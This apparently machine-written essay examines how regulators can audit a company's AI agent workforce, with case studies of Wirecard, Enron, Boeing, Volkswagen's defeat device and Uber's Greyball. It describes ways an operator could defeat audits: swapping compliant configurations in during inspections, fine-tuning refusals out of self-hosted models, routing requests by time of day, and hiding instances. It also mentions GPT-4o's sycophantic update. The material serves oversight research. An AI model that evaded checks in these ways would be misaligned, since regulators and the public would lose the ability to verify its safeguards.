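# Point-in-time audits and continuous assurance when organizations game inspections

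## What must an auditor confirm about an AI workforce?

A point-in-time audit, such as a fire inspector's yearly visit, reaches a conclusion that holds for one date or a short period. Continuous assurance means gathering and checking evidence all the time, so that a change shows soon after it happens. An alarm wired to the fire station comes closer to this. The difference matters most when the organization being audited, the auditee, has a reason to game the check, because the auditee can show its auditors a compliant system and run a different one for the rest of the year. Companies did this long before they had AI, but an organization that has AI systems do its work can switch systems by changing settings, and switch back just as fast.

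### Audit, inspection and assurance

Inspection is the narrowest of these terms. NIST, the US standards institute, adapts an international standard to define it as examining an item and determining whether it conforms to requirements. The item might be a boiler or a batch of meat. An audit also covers the organization around the item. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI models, defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims. Auditors in this proposal both verify (confirm whether a specific claim is true) and evaluate (measure the properties of a system or organization).

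An audit gives the reader of the auditor's report assurance. The international standard for such work, as it appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022), involves a practitioner who gathers evidence, a responsible party who answers for the thing under examination, and intended users who will rely on the conclusion. Assurance can be reasonable or limited. Under reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to state an opinion outright. Under limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement. Both leave some risk that the practitioner will sign off on a false statement.

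### A date, a period and the present

Accountants also classify conclusions by the time they cover. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022) sets out two types of report on firms that run services for other companies. In a type 1 report, the auditor concludes that the firm's description of its system was fair and its controls were suitably designed on a specified date. In a type 2 report, which covers a specified period, the auditor also concludes that the controls operated effectively throughout, and describes the tests and their results. In the American version, the period is typically six to 12 months, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025).

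A type 1 report is evidence that suitable controls were in place on a single date, such as June 30, but not that anyone used them. A type 2 report adds evidence that the controls operated over a period, but a report on the year to June does not cover October. *Continuous Auditing*, guidance from the Institute of Internal Auditors, describes a similar lag in internal auditing, where auditors traditionally tested controls on a cycle, often months after the business activity.

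Where controls change slowly, relying on a June audit in October does little harm, since the controls are probably much the same. Brundage and colleagues think that a conclusion about an AI system that was accurate at the time of the assessment may mislead within days or weeks. They want every finding to list the conditions on which it rests, and to lapse when one of them changes. Only continuous assurance supplies the ongoing evidence needed to support a conclusion about the present.

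Whether a cheating auditee gets caught also depends on timing. The notice period is the time between the auditee learning of a check and the check itself. The switching time is how long the auditee needs to replace the system it was running with a compliant one. If the switching time is shorter than the notice period, the auditee can have the compliant system running before anyone arrives. This makes unannounced checks appealing, since the auditee does not know their date beforehand.

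### The company with 10,000 agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision, using tools such as email, a code editor or a payment system. An organization's AI workforce is all the running copies of the agents that do its work, so one model running in 10,000 copies is a workforce of 10,000. Suppose a company with a workforce of that size tells its regulator that all its agents run an approved model with its refusals intact. A refusal is the model's trained tendency to decline certain requests, such as a request to forge a safety record. Refusals and filters that block dangerous outputs are both examples of safeguards, the parts of a system meant to prevent harm.

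The regulator has good reason to ask about refusals. A human clerk can refuse an unlawful order, and an employer who means to break the law has to plan for that. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems should be able to report wrongdoing, describes a concern from earlier research that digital workplaces could remove every agent's ability to disobey, possibly including the humans'. A company that intended to break the law would want to eliminate refusals without anyone noticing.

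"An approved model" is an imprecise phrase, though. The regulator needs to specify the configuration, which is everything that determines how an instance behaves. That includes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), any fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every task), the filters, the tools and the permissions. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, would add the sources from which the model retrieves information, the software and hardware that serve it, and the routing that decides which machine or model gets a request. The company could leave the weights unchanged but switch off the output filter and let the agents make payments, and still say truthfully that the agents run the approved model.

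The regulator also can't approve one exact configuration and treat every departure from it as a breach, because honest operators constantly change things for speed or cost. *CertClaim* (2026), which proposes a way to check what model a coding-agent service is running, reports that existing methods either wrongly flag honest providers after authorized changes or miss models derived from the one the provider named. It proposes writing the authorized deployments into the claim, then checking whether any one of them explains all the evidence. The "approved configuration" is therefore better understood as a list settled in advance. A long list spares the company false accusations, but someone has to test the safeguards of every configuration on it.

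### Four parts of one claim

The company's sentence to its regulator contains four claims. *Identity* means that this instance is running an approved configuration at this moment. *Coverage* means that every instance doing real work is running one. *Duration* means that these instances run one between checks as well as during them. *Effectiveness* means that the safeguards in the approved configuration work.

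Let A be the list of approved configurations, W the set of instances doing real work, T the period in question, and c(i, t) the configuration that instance i runs at time t. The company claims that c(i, t) ∈ A for every i in W and every t in T, and that the safeguards in every member of A work. Identity is the first claim for a single i and a single t. Coverage extends it across W, and duration extends it across T. Effectiveness is the second claim, which does not depend on what any instance is running.

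The two extensions are large. A workforce of 10,000 instances running all year adds up to 3.65 million instance-days, and an auditor who tests 50 instances on one day has examined 50 of them, or one in 73,000. The auditor must infer the rest, and that inference is sound only if the auditee could not influence which instances the auditor saw, or when. In the sections that follow, each method of checking is judged by these four parts.

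Financial auditors already divide claims in a similar way. The PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors, lists categories of assertion in its evidence standard, *AS 1105*. One category is that assets exist at a given date and that recorded transactions occurred during a given period. Completeness, the assertion that nothing is missing from the accounts, is a separate category with its own evidence.

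**Identity and effectiveness** are separate claims that are easily confused. Ristea and Mavroudis note that "this system has property P" asserts both that somebody tested some configuration and found P, and that the system now using that name is the one they tested. Even excellent testing may produce a result that describes a system nobody runs any more. Model substitution, which means serving a different model from the one named, is the deliberate version of this failure. An auditor with access to the machines can look for it in the files loaded on them. An auditor without that access has to rely on a black-box test, which examines only a system's inputs and outputs.

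Effectiveness can fail even when the other three parts (identity, coverage and duration) hold. Brundage and colleagues point out that safe components do not always make a safe system, and a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still enable harm as part of an agent that chains many tool calls together. Tests of refusals in conversation are therefore weak evidence of how safely 10,000 agents with tools will behave. But swapping configurations around an inspection chiefly undermines the other three parts, and better safety tests do not fix that.

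Nuclear inspectors also have to confirm **coverage**. The International Atomic Energy Agency must verify that states' declarations of their nuclear material are both correct and complete, so that there is credible assurance that no undeclared activity exists (IAEA, 2013). This requirement gained prominence after the agency uncovered Iraq's covert weapons program in 1991, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that safeguards agreements should serve to verify both correctness and completeness (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021). Completeness is much harder to verify. An article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* acknowledges that inspectors cannot do so effectively without a high level of cooperation from the state, but a state with something to hide is the least likely to cooperate.

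Brundage and colleagues call the AI version of this problem portfolio blindness, which means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as representative of the whole. Developers keep many models, including internal research versions, previews for partners, variants tuned for particular customers, and staff tools with wider permissions than the public product. A favorable finding about the flagship can be correct and still mislead. The paper covers companies that develop frontier models, not those that only deploy them, but an auditor could easily make the same mistake with a deployer. If the company with 10,000 agents offers its customer-service agents for testing, the auditor learns little about the 300 that move money. Audits at the lower two of the paper's four proposed AI Assurance Levels would not detect undisclosed systems.

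An auditor can look for hidden instances by starting with the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which an operator verifiably reports every workload and shows that together they add up to the full capacity of its data centers, leaving no room for an undeclared one. This works only if the list of data centers is complete, so it would miss capacity that the company quietly rents elsewhere.

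Coverage also requires a rule for when two running copies count as the same system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the European Union's AI Act has no auditable rule of its own for this and largely leaves the matter to other instruments. Ferrario would treat two systems as the same at a given time if they perform the same function, are subject to the same requirements for functioning properly, and meet them to the same degree. Two instances with different weights could pass this test, which makes it too permissive for a regulator who approved a particular model, though it may suit a buyer comparing products.

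**Duration** is hard to confirm because of what Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. The model stays the same, but someone enables a new tool, relaxes a filter's threshold, or changes which requests go to which model, and the audit result goes out of date. This can happen without bad faith. Ferrario describes a hospital triage system that passed certification, after which its provider retrained it overnight for about a month in response to a disease outbreak. Accuracy held steady and the provider insisted it was the same system, but many clinicians thought it was a different one that needed a full reassessment. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment, but someone must still notice the modification and judge it substantial.

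Brundage and colleagues list routing that differs by time of day as an example of drift. Such routing is an ordinary way to manage load, but it would also let a company run the approved configuration during inspectors' working hours and a different one at night.

### Why software is not like staff

An employer who wanted 10,000 people to drop a safety rule would have to tell them or their managers. Some would object, and others would keep the email. Even if the employer covered up the change well, an investigator could ask any of these thousands of witnesses, years later, what the old rule had been and when it changed.

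An AI workforce removes most of that friction. Agents are easy to copy, so a company can keep a compliant set ready for inspection alongside the set that does the work. A swap can take seconds, so almost any notice period leaves enough time for one. The swap also leaves no colleague who can report how the old agents behaved, because the new ones have no information about their predecessors unless someone gives them the records.

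People still write the routing rules and approve the changes, and they can disclose what they know. Computer systems also keep logs, which are often more detailed than any personnel file. But hiding something may require the silence of only a handful of engineers instead of thousands of people, and the auditee usually holds the logs.

### Rented and self-hosted agents

How much a company can confirm about its AI agents depends on where they run. Many organizations rent agents, sending each task to a provider that runs the model on its own machines. The customer writes its own instructions and chooses the tools and permissions, and the provider controls the rest. For a coding agent, according to *CertClaim*, that includes the weights, the sampling settings, the reasoning mode, the numerical format and any system prompts the provider adds. A company that rents agents may therefore make a false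 statement to its regulator in good faith.

In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, and OpenAI rolled it back within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that the model kept the same name throughout, so users could not tell which version they had, and researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied. They then examined the most detailed version marker any provider offered, a "fingerprint" field that OpenAI attaches to its answers. In 69,600 observations of six named models over two months, they found none stable enough to support a safety claim, including the dated snapshots that OpenAI offers as fixed versions. A changed fingerprint does not necessarily mean that the model refuses different requests, but customers have no way to rule that out.

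Under the carve-out method in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' standard on service organizations, the auditor excludes a subcontractor's own controls and examines only how the client monitors the subcontractor. If an audit of a company with rented agents carved out the model provider, it would provide almost no evidence about the weights. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Renting does give the regulator one advantage, because a second party, the provider, knows which model it served and has its own records and reputation to protect.

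A self-hosting organization runs the model on machines it controls. It holds the weights, prompts, filters and logs, and no outside party sees any of them in use. It can fine-tune a copy of the model to remove its refusals and show inspectors the original. The organization handles all the evidence before the regulator receives it, unless the hardware itself supplies evidence, as remote attestation tries to do with a signed statement of which code a machine has loaded. A company can also use both rented and self-hosted agents. If it rents 9,000 agents and runs 1,000 on its own servers, the provider's records may be complete and accurate for the rented agents but contain nothing about the other 1,000.

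## How did Wirecard, Enron and Boeing satisfy those who checked them?

Wirecard, a German payments company, controlled the evidence that its auditor received and gave it forged papers as proof of cash. An organization that hosts its own AI agents has similar control over evidence. Enron, an American energy trader, moved debts and losses into entities that its auditor agreed to leave out of the accounts. Boeing described one version of a flight-control function to its regulator and then built a stronger one. Qualified people examined and approved all three companies. The checks failed in different ways, and a remedy for one failure would have done little about the others.

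### Wirecard's trustee accounts

Wirecard processed electronic payments for merchants. Its managers said that partner firms processed payments for it in countries where it had no license, and that the cash from this business was in escrow accounts, which a trustee holds for someone else. According to a Financial Times article republished in The Irish Times, Wirecard reported about €150 million in these accounts for the end of 2015. By June 2020 the figure had grown to €1.9 billion, and Wirecard then admitted that the money did not exist.

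EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, audited Wirecard for a decade and approved its accounts every year until the last. According to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, between 2016 and 2018 EY never checked the balance with OCBC, the Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion. It accepted documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee, a Singapore firm called Citadelle Corporate Services. A person briefed on the details said that OCBC had no banking relationship with Wirecard and no escrow account in the trustee's name, so asking the bank could have ended the fraud years earlier.

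Wirecard's deception nearly ended in 2016. In February and March, EY asked Citadelle in writing to confirm the balances for the whole group and split them by company. Shan Rajaratnam, a director of Citadelle, wrote back that on December 31, 2015 his firm had held no money for Wirecard or any of its subsidiaries. This was true, and he seems to have said so by accident, because the people involved in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate.

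On March 29 EY emailed Wirecard, asking it to "clarify the matter". Stephan von Erffa, Wirecard's head of accounting, replied that the trustee, Citadelle, had been talking only about "direct cash", not "trustee cash". He added that EY would surely get a second confirmation, since Citadelle always worked on these things in two departments. (Someone senior in Wirecard's finance department later told prosecutors that they had no idea what "direct cash" meant.) That same day Citadelle emailed Wirecard to confirm that it did hold the €150 million, and gave EY the same assurance.

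EY had the true answer in writing but gave it to Wirecard to explain. It could instead have called Rajaratnam without telling Wirecard, or gone to the bank. Wirecard learned which piece of evidence had failed and replaced it in less than a day.

In later years the papers were forgeries from the start. Oliver Bellenhaus, a senior Wirecard executive who is on trial for the fraud and has become the chief witness, told the court in Munich that he made fake bank statements and balance confirmations in Citadelle's name. Wirecard passed them to Citadelle in Singapore, which sent them to EY, so documents made inside Wirecard looked to EY like third-party evidence. Bellenhaus has reasons to please the judges, but the 2016 emails are independent of his testimony, and Singapore police have announced 14 charges against Rajaratnam for falsifying documents.

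EY has defended itself on two grounds. The first is that the rules allowed what it did. Christian Orth, a partner at EY Germany, told a parliamentary committee that relying on the trustees' information was in line with auditing standards, according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor*. The firm has also cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws. Hansrudi Lenz, a professor of accounting at Würzburg, disputed this defense, saying that an auditor must have full control over how confirmations are delivered and that procedural guidelines required this. EY's second defense is that the fraud was too elaborate for even a robust audit to catch. This is only half convincing, because forgery explains why the documents looked right but not why EY went so long without asking the one institution that had no part in producing them.

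Auditors can also be deceived when they ask the bank directly. Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, describes how Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, got its auditors to send bank confirmation requests to an address belonging to one of its lawyers. Brian Fox, a former accountant, told Kahn that auditors often rely on contact details supplied by the client. In other frauds, the company directs the auditor's letter to an accomplice inside the bank, who replies on real letterhead. Fox founded a company that sells secure electronic confirmations, so he has an interest in making letters look unsafe, but Parmalat's fraud did rely on misdirected requests. He also knows of executives who deliberately chose obscure foreign banks outside his network. The banks that Wirecard named were also outside it.

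### How the cash disappeared

Journalists did more than auditors to start Wirecard's collapse. In February 2019 the Financial Times reported accounting irregularities in Singapore. EY put more staff on the 2018 audit, concluded that the wrongdoing was confined to Singapore, and signed off on the accounts with an unusual added passage about the case. After another article that October, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, a rival of EY, for a special audit. In April 2020 KPMG reported that it could not confirm that the deposits existed, because it could not obtain original documents from the banks and did not accept copies as sufficient. It could not prove fraud from the missing documents alone.

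In early 2020 EY learned that the trust accounts had supposedly moved from Singapore to the Philippines. "That's when the fire alarm went off for me," Orth told the committee. EY then tried a different test, asking Wirecard to transfer €440 million out of the accounts in four payments. Completed transfers would show that the money existed, which bank statements could not do because they can be forged. Wirecard kept putting the payments off. EY also had certificates from the Philippine banks, but when it interviewed the banks' top managers, they admitted that these were "spurious".

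EY took its findings to the financial regulator and to Wirecard's supervisory board on June 15 and refused to sign the accounts that week. The Philippine central bank confirmed that the €1.9 billion had never entered the country's financial system, according to DW's *Wirecard committed 'elaborate fraud' say auditors* (2020). Wirecard filed for insolvency on June 25, owing creditors about €3.5 billion.

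The courts have taken much longer. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, has been on trial in Munich since December 2022 and says he was a victim of the fraud. His deputy, Jan Marsalek, fled to Russia. The Irish Times' *Wirecard trial shows the risks of slow legal process* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the judges had sat more than 260 times and heard more than 220 witnesses. In September 2026 the judges called Braun's claim to be a victim baseless, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). They plan to give their verdict on him and two co-defendants on January 14, 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

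In April 2023 APAS, Germany's audit oversight body, fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies of public interest. The fine was about a twentieth of the nearly €10 million that EY had earned from auditing Wirecard. Shareholders have also sued EY for damages. In October 2026 Germany's top civil court ruled that claims against an auditor do not fall under the old law on model proceedings, in which one case decides common questions for thousands of investors (Schebitz, *Wirecard*, 2026). The ruling does not settle whether EY was negligent. Abendzeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) treats it as confirming a February 2025 ruling that had dampened shareholders' hopes, but the investors' lawyers welcomed the new ruling because they can now ask to resume their suspended individual suits.

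American rules on cash have become stricter since then. *AS 2310*, a PCAOB standard for audits of financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025, requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties or directly access records that a knowledgeable outside source maintains. Auditors must also keep control of the confirmation process. A company could still corrupt someone at the bank, but an auditor following this standard could not leave the bank out, as EY did with OCBC.

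### Enron's entities

Enron led investors to believe that its debts were lower and its profits higher than they were. It did this mostly through real entities with contracts, lawyers and bank loans, and did not need to invent a bank balance. The fullest early account is the Powers Report of February 2002, which came from a board committee led by William Powers, a law school dean. One of the committee's three members had chaired the board's finance committee at the time of the transactions, so the report's judgments of the board warrant some caution. Its account of the transactions has held up well.

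Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could leave a special-purpose entity off its balance sheet if an independent investor controlled the entity and had put in at least 3 percent of its capital, at real risk of loss. Keeping the entity's debts out of the company's accounts therefore depended heavily on a small investment, which could be found or faked.

In 1997 Enron wanted to buy out a pension fund's half of a joint venture, JEDI, without bringing JEDI's debts into its own accounts. It set up an entity called Chewco as the buyer, under the control of Michael Kopper, an Enron employee. Chewco paid $383 million, nearly all of it borrowed. To stay out of Enron's accounts, it needed outside equity of at least 3 percent, or about $11.5 million. Barclays, a British bank, supplied $11.4 million in loans documented to look like equity, and Kopper and a friend added about $125,000. On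 paper, that was just enough. But Barclays required $6.6 million in cash as security, and the cash came from JEDI. That left at most $4.9 million of outside money at risk, or 1.3 percent.

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, accepted the arrangement. Andersen's chief executive told Congress in December 2001 that Enron had not disclosed the cash collateral, without which the structure would have failed the test. When Enron put Chewco and JEDI back into its accounts in November 2001, its reported debt for 1997 rose by $711 million and its profit for that year fell by $28 million, from $105 million.

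Enron used other entities to improve its accounts on particular dates. Its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron. In the last two quarters of 1999, Enron sold them interests in seven assets. It bought back five after the reporting periods had closed, some within months. A balance sheet shows a company's position on a single date, and Enron chose its trades to suit that date. An investor reading the year-end balance sheet saw a company that had sold assets to an outside buyer.

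Another group of entities, the Raptors, supposedly insured Enron against losses on its investments. But the Raptors' ability to pay depended largely on Enron's own shares, so Enron was insuring itself. The Powers committee found that these deals overstated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001. When Enron's share price fell in 2001, the Raptors could no longer cover the losses.

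Andersen charged Enron $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions, on top of its normal audit fees, so it was auditing structures it had helped design. In 2000 it earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. The size of these fees does not prove that they influenced Andersen's judgment, though researchers have since run experiments on how auditors report when someone other than the auditee pays them. Enron misled Andersen about the collateral, but Andersen knew most of the other facts when it agreed that the entities belonged outside Enron's accounts.

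### The staged trading room

Enron also staged a busy trading room for visitors, which is the example here that comes closest to running one system for inspectors and another for the rest of the year. In 1998, Wall Street analysts came to its Houston headquarters for their annual meeting. They had no power to audit Enron, but their recommendations affected its share price. Enron wanted to impress them with a new division that sold energy services to businesses. Former employees told reporters in 2002 that managers had equipped a trading room on an empty floor and filled it with about 75 people, including secretaries, who pretended to make deals by phone while the analysts walked through.

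These are recollections from people who had just lost their jobs and savings, and they came out four years after the event. The episode still shows how much labor a staged inspection used to take. Enron had to find desks, computers and screens, and rehearse the employees who took part. Those employees all knew about the staging, which is how the public found out. Enron was able to prepare all this because it knew when the analysts were coming.

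On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, began asking questions. From October 23, Andersen's Enron team in Houston shredded documents and deleted files under a retention policy that an Andersen lawyer had just reminded staff to follow. The team stopped on November 9, after a subpoena arrived. Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

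A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction of justice in June 2002, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong. The justices did not dispute that Andersen had shredded Enron documents. The firm had destroyed part of its working papers, which are often the only record of what an auditor saw and accepted.

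### Boeing's changed function

Boeing claimed that the 737 MAX met US airworthiness standards and that pilots of older 737s could move to it after a short computer course, without simulator training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes.

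In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS automatically moves the horizontal part of the tail when the nose points too steeply upward.

The FAA does not have the staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes employees of the manufacturer to approve designs and compliance on its behalf. Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) collects the findings of a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel found too few FAA specialists on the new design, and signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of its employees who held FAA authority. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification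 Report* (2019) explains that the panel also concluded the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. Any regulator that delegates will find it hard to decide which parts are risky enough to check itself, because much of what it knows about the risks comes from the company.

Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never make. It could originally move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing's engineers extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. They also removed the condition that the aircraft be pulling hard through a turn, so one sensor's reading was now enough to activate MCAS. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, described this as a change "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

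In a timeline published in June 2020, the US Transportation Department's Inspector General traced who knew about the change. Boeing did not send certification documents detailing it to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew, but key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training told the Inspector General they did not. The safety assessment those engineers relied on still described the weaker MCAS. In March 2016, the month Boeing approved the redesign, its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA whether Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. FAA engineers first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the first crash.

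The rules made it easier to miss a change like this. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, and under the FAA's Changed Product Rule a manufacturer need only show compliance for the parts it has changed and those the change affects. The joint panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that it worked for separate changes but did not adequately deal with how changes add up and interact. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a staff report for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, treats two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months as evidence that the regulatory system itself was flawed.

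How much of this was deceit is still disputed. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Democratic staff wrote that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots "in several critical instances", and that Republicans on the committee called the staff's report "partisan". In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility in a deal that deferred prosecution. At Forkner's fraud trial, his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the expanded function, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The acquittal leaves open the possibility that nobody set out to deceive the regulator, but the Inspector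 General's finding that key FAA staff were working from an outdated description still stands.

The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had breached its deal with the department by failing to set up and enforce a proper anti-fraud program, and in December 2024 a judge rejected a proposed guilty plea (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. The Boeing Company*). The department then agreed not to prosecute in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. The agreement lets Boeing pick its own compliance consultant, whereas the rejected plea would have imposed an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). A federal appeals court refused to revive the case on March 31, 2026 (Fifth Circuit, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026) and declined to rehear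 it in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

### Inspectors on the factory floor

On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX 9 flown by Alaska Airlines, minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel the previous September to let others repair rivets, and had closed it without putting the bolts back. They also had not created the required record of the removal, which would have triggered an inspection.

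In this accident, which was unrelated to MCAS, the approved design was sound but the aircraft that left the factory did not match it. An auditor would have had trouble finding the problem in Boeing's files, because they contained nothing about it. Someone watching the work or looking behind the trim might have noticed it.

The FAA drew much the same conclusion. It capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, audited the factory and sent more inspectors to Boeing and to the supplier that built the fuselage. In June 2024 its administrator, Mike Whitaker, told a Senate committee that the agency had been "too hands-off" and had focused too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. He said it would continue to audit, but would also keep more inspectors in the factories to talk to workers and watch them work.

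It is too early to say how well this works. The Inspector General concluded in October 2024 that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were still not effective. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA wanted its inspectors to spend less time on final certificates and more on the production line, where the bolts had gone missing.

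### Three different failures

Forged evidence, as at Wirecard, defeats *identity*, one of the four parts of the company's claim to its regulator. EY could have picked one account on one day and still received a false answer, and without identity, coverage and duration can't be established either. More frequent checks would not have helped. Had EY asked Citadelle for a statement every week, Bellenhaus would have forged 52 a year. Similarly, a live feed of logs naming the approved model does not help a regulator if the company can write whatever it likes in the logs. EY finally made progress when it asked for a transfer, which forged paper could not produce, and questioned senior people at the banks.

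Enron's entities defeat *coverage*. An auditor could have tested every entry in Enron's consolidated accounts and found each one properly recorded, because the debts that mattered were in entities outside those accounts. The company with 10,000 agents could do the same by moving its riskiest work to a subsidiary, or to a contractor whose agents don't count as its workforce. The auditor then has to justify what belongs inside the audit's boundary, and is better placed to do so if the auditee isn't paying for that judgment. Enron's sales at the end of 1999 also undermine *duration*, since some of the assets were outside the company only around the reporting date.

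Boeing's case is mainly a failure of duration. Boeing's description of MCAS was accurate when written, but the function later changed and the approval still relied on the old description. *Effectiveness* then failed as well, because the assessment that found MCAS safe enough had covered a weaker version. An AI company's approval could fail in the same way through configuration drift, if its engineers told the testing team about a new permission but not the people who deal with the regulator.

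Boeing put the stronger version of MCAS on both the aircraft that the FAA certified and those it sold to airlines, and some FAA staff knew about it. A surprise visit to the factory would have found the same software as a visit planned months ahead. The FAA needed a rule that a fourfold increase in what MCAS could do canceled the earlier assessment, and someone whose job was to compare the aircraft with the paperwork.

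## When has software behaved differently for inspectors than for everyone else?

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software behaved one way in a regulator's laboratory and another on the road. Each car contained both the compliant system and the one used in normal driving, and switched between them automatically. Boeing, by contrast, gave the FAA and the airlines the same software.

### Volkswagen's laboratory mode

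The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies cars for sale in the United States using a laboratory test in which a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds on rollers. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's American diesels had software that detected this test. It used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and limited them the rest of the time.

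The cars emitted excess nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs. In normal driving, the 2.0-liter cars emitted up to 40 times the legal standard and the 3.0-liter cars up to nine times, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), writing for the Congressional Research Service, gives a range of 10 to 40 times for the 2.0-liter cars. About 590,000 cars had the software.

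The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads, expecting to show Europe that such cars could be clean. The team put portable instruments in three cars and drove them over ordinary routes. In results published in May 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx standard and a Passat five to 20 times, while a BMW X5 mostly stayed at or below it. The BMW's result made it hard to blame the instruments or the traffic. Yet the same two Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers in California's state laboratory.

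This work raised the questions that led the EPA and California to the software, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, but getting an answer took 16 months. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that helped only a little. The regulators had more leverage than EY had at Wirecard. Carmakers can't sell a car in the United States without an EPA certificate, as the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains, and the regulators would not approve the 2016 diesels until Volkswagen accounted for the readings. Volkswagen confessed in September 2015, and in January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

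A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA wrote to all carmakers that it was adding checks for such software to its tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. The agency wrote that it might test a car in any conditions a driver could reasonably be expected to meet, and an EPA official told reporters that carmakers did not need to know what the new tests were. The European Union had begun preparing a road test before the scandal. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass this test, which used portable instruments like those the researchers had used. At first, a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road.

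A surprise inspection using the usual test would not have caught Volkswagen, because the software responded to the test procedure regardless of the date. Unannounced checks remove the notice period, but these cars could switch their behavior almost instantly without any notice. The EPA's better remedy was to make the test itself unpredictable.

### Uber's false app

In December 2014 the ride-hailing company Uber started operating in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission. City inspectors posed as riders to catch its drivers. Uber had tagged some of the inspectors' accounts, and the app showed those accounts cars that did not exist, or no cars at all, while other people in Portland got rides. If an inspector managed to book a real car, the driver could cancel.

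Uber called the tool Greyball. To identify officials, its staff drew a digital boundary around government offices and watched for people who kept opening and closing the app inside it. They also checked whether a rider's credit card belonged to an institution such as a police credit union. The inspectors could not see any of this, because a request that failed through Uber's deception looked much like one that failed because the city was busy.

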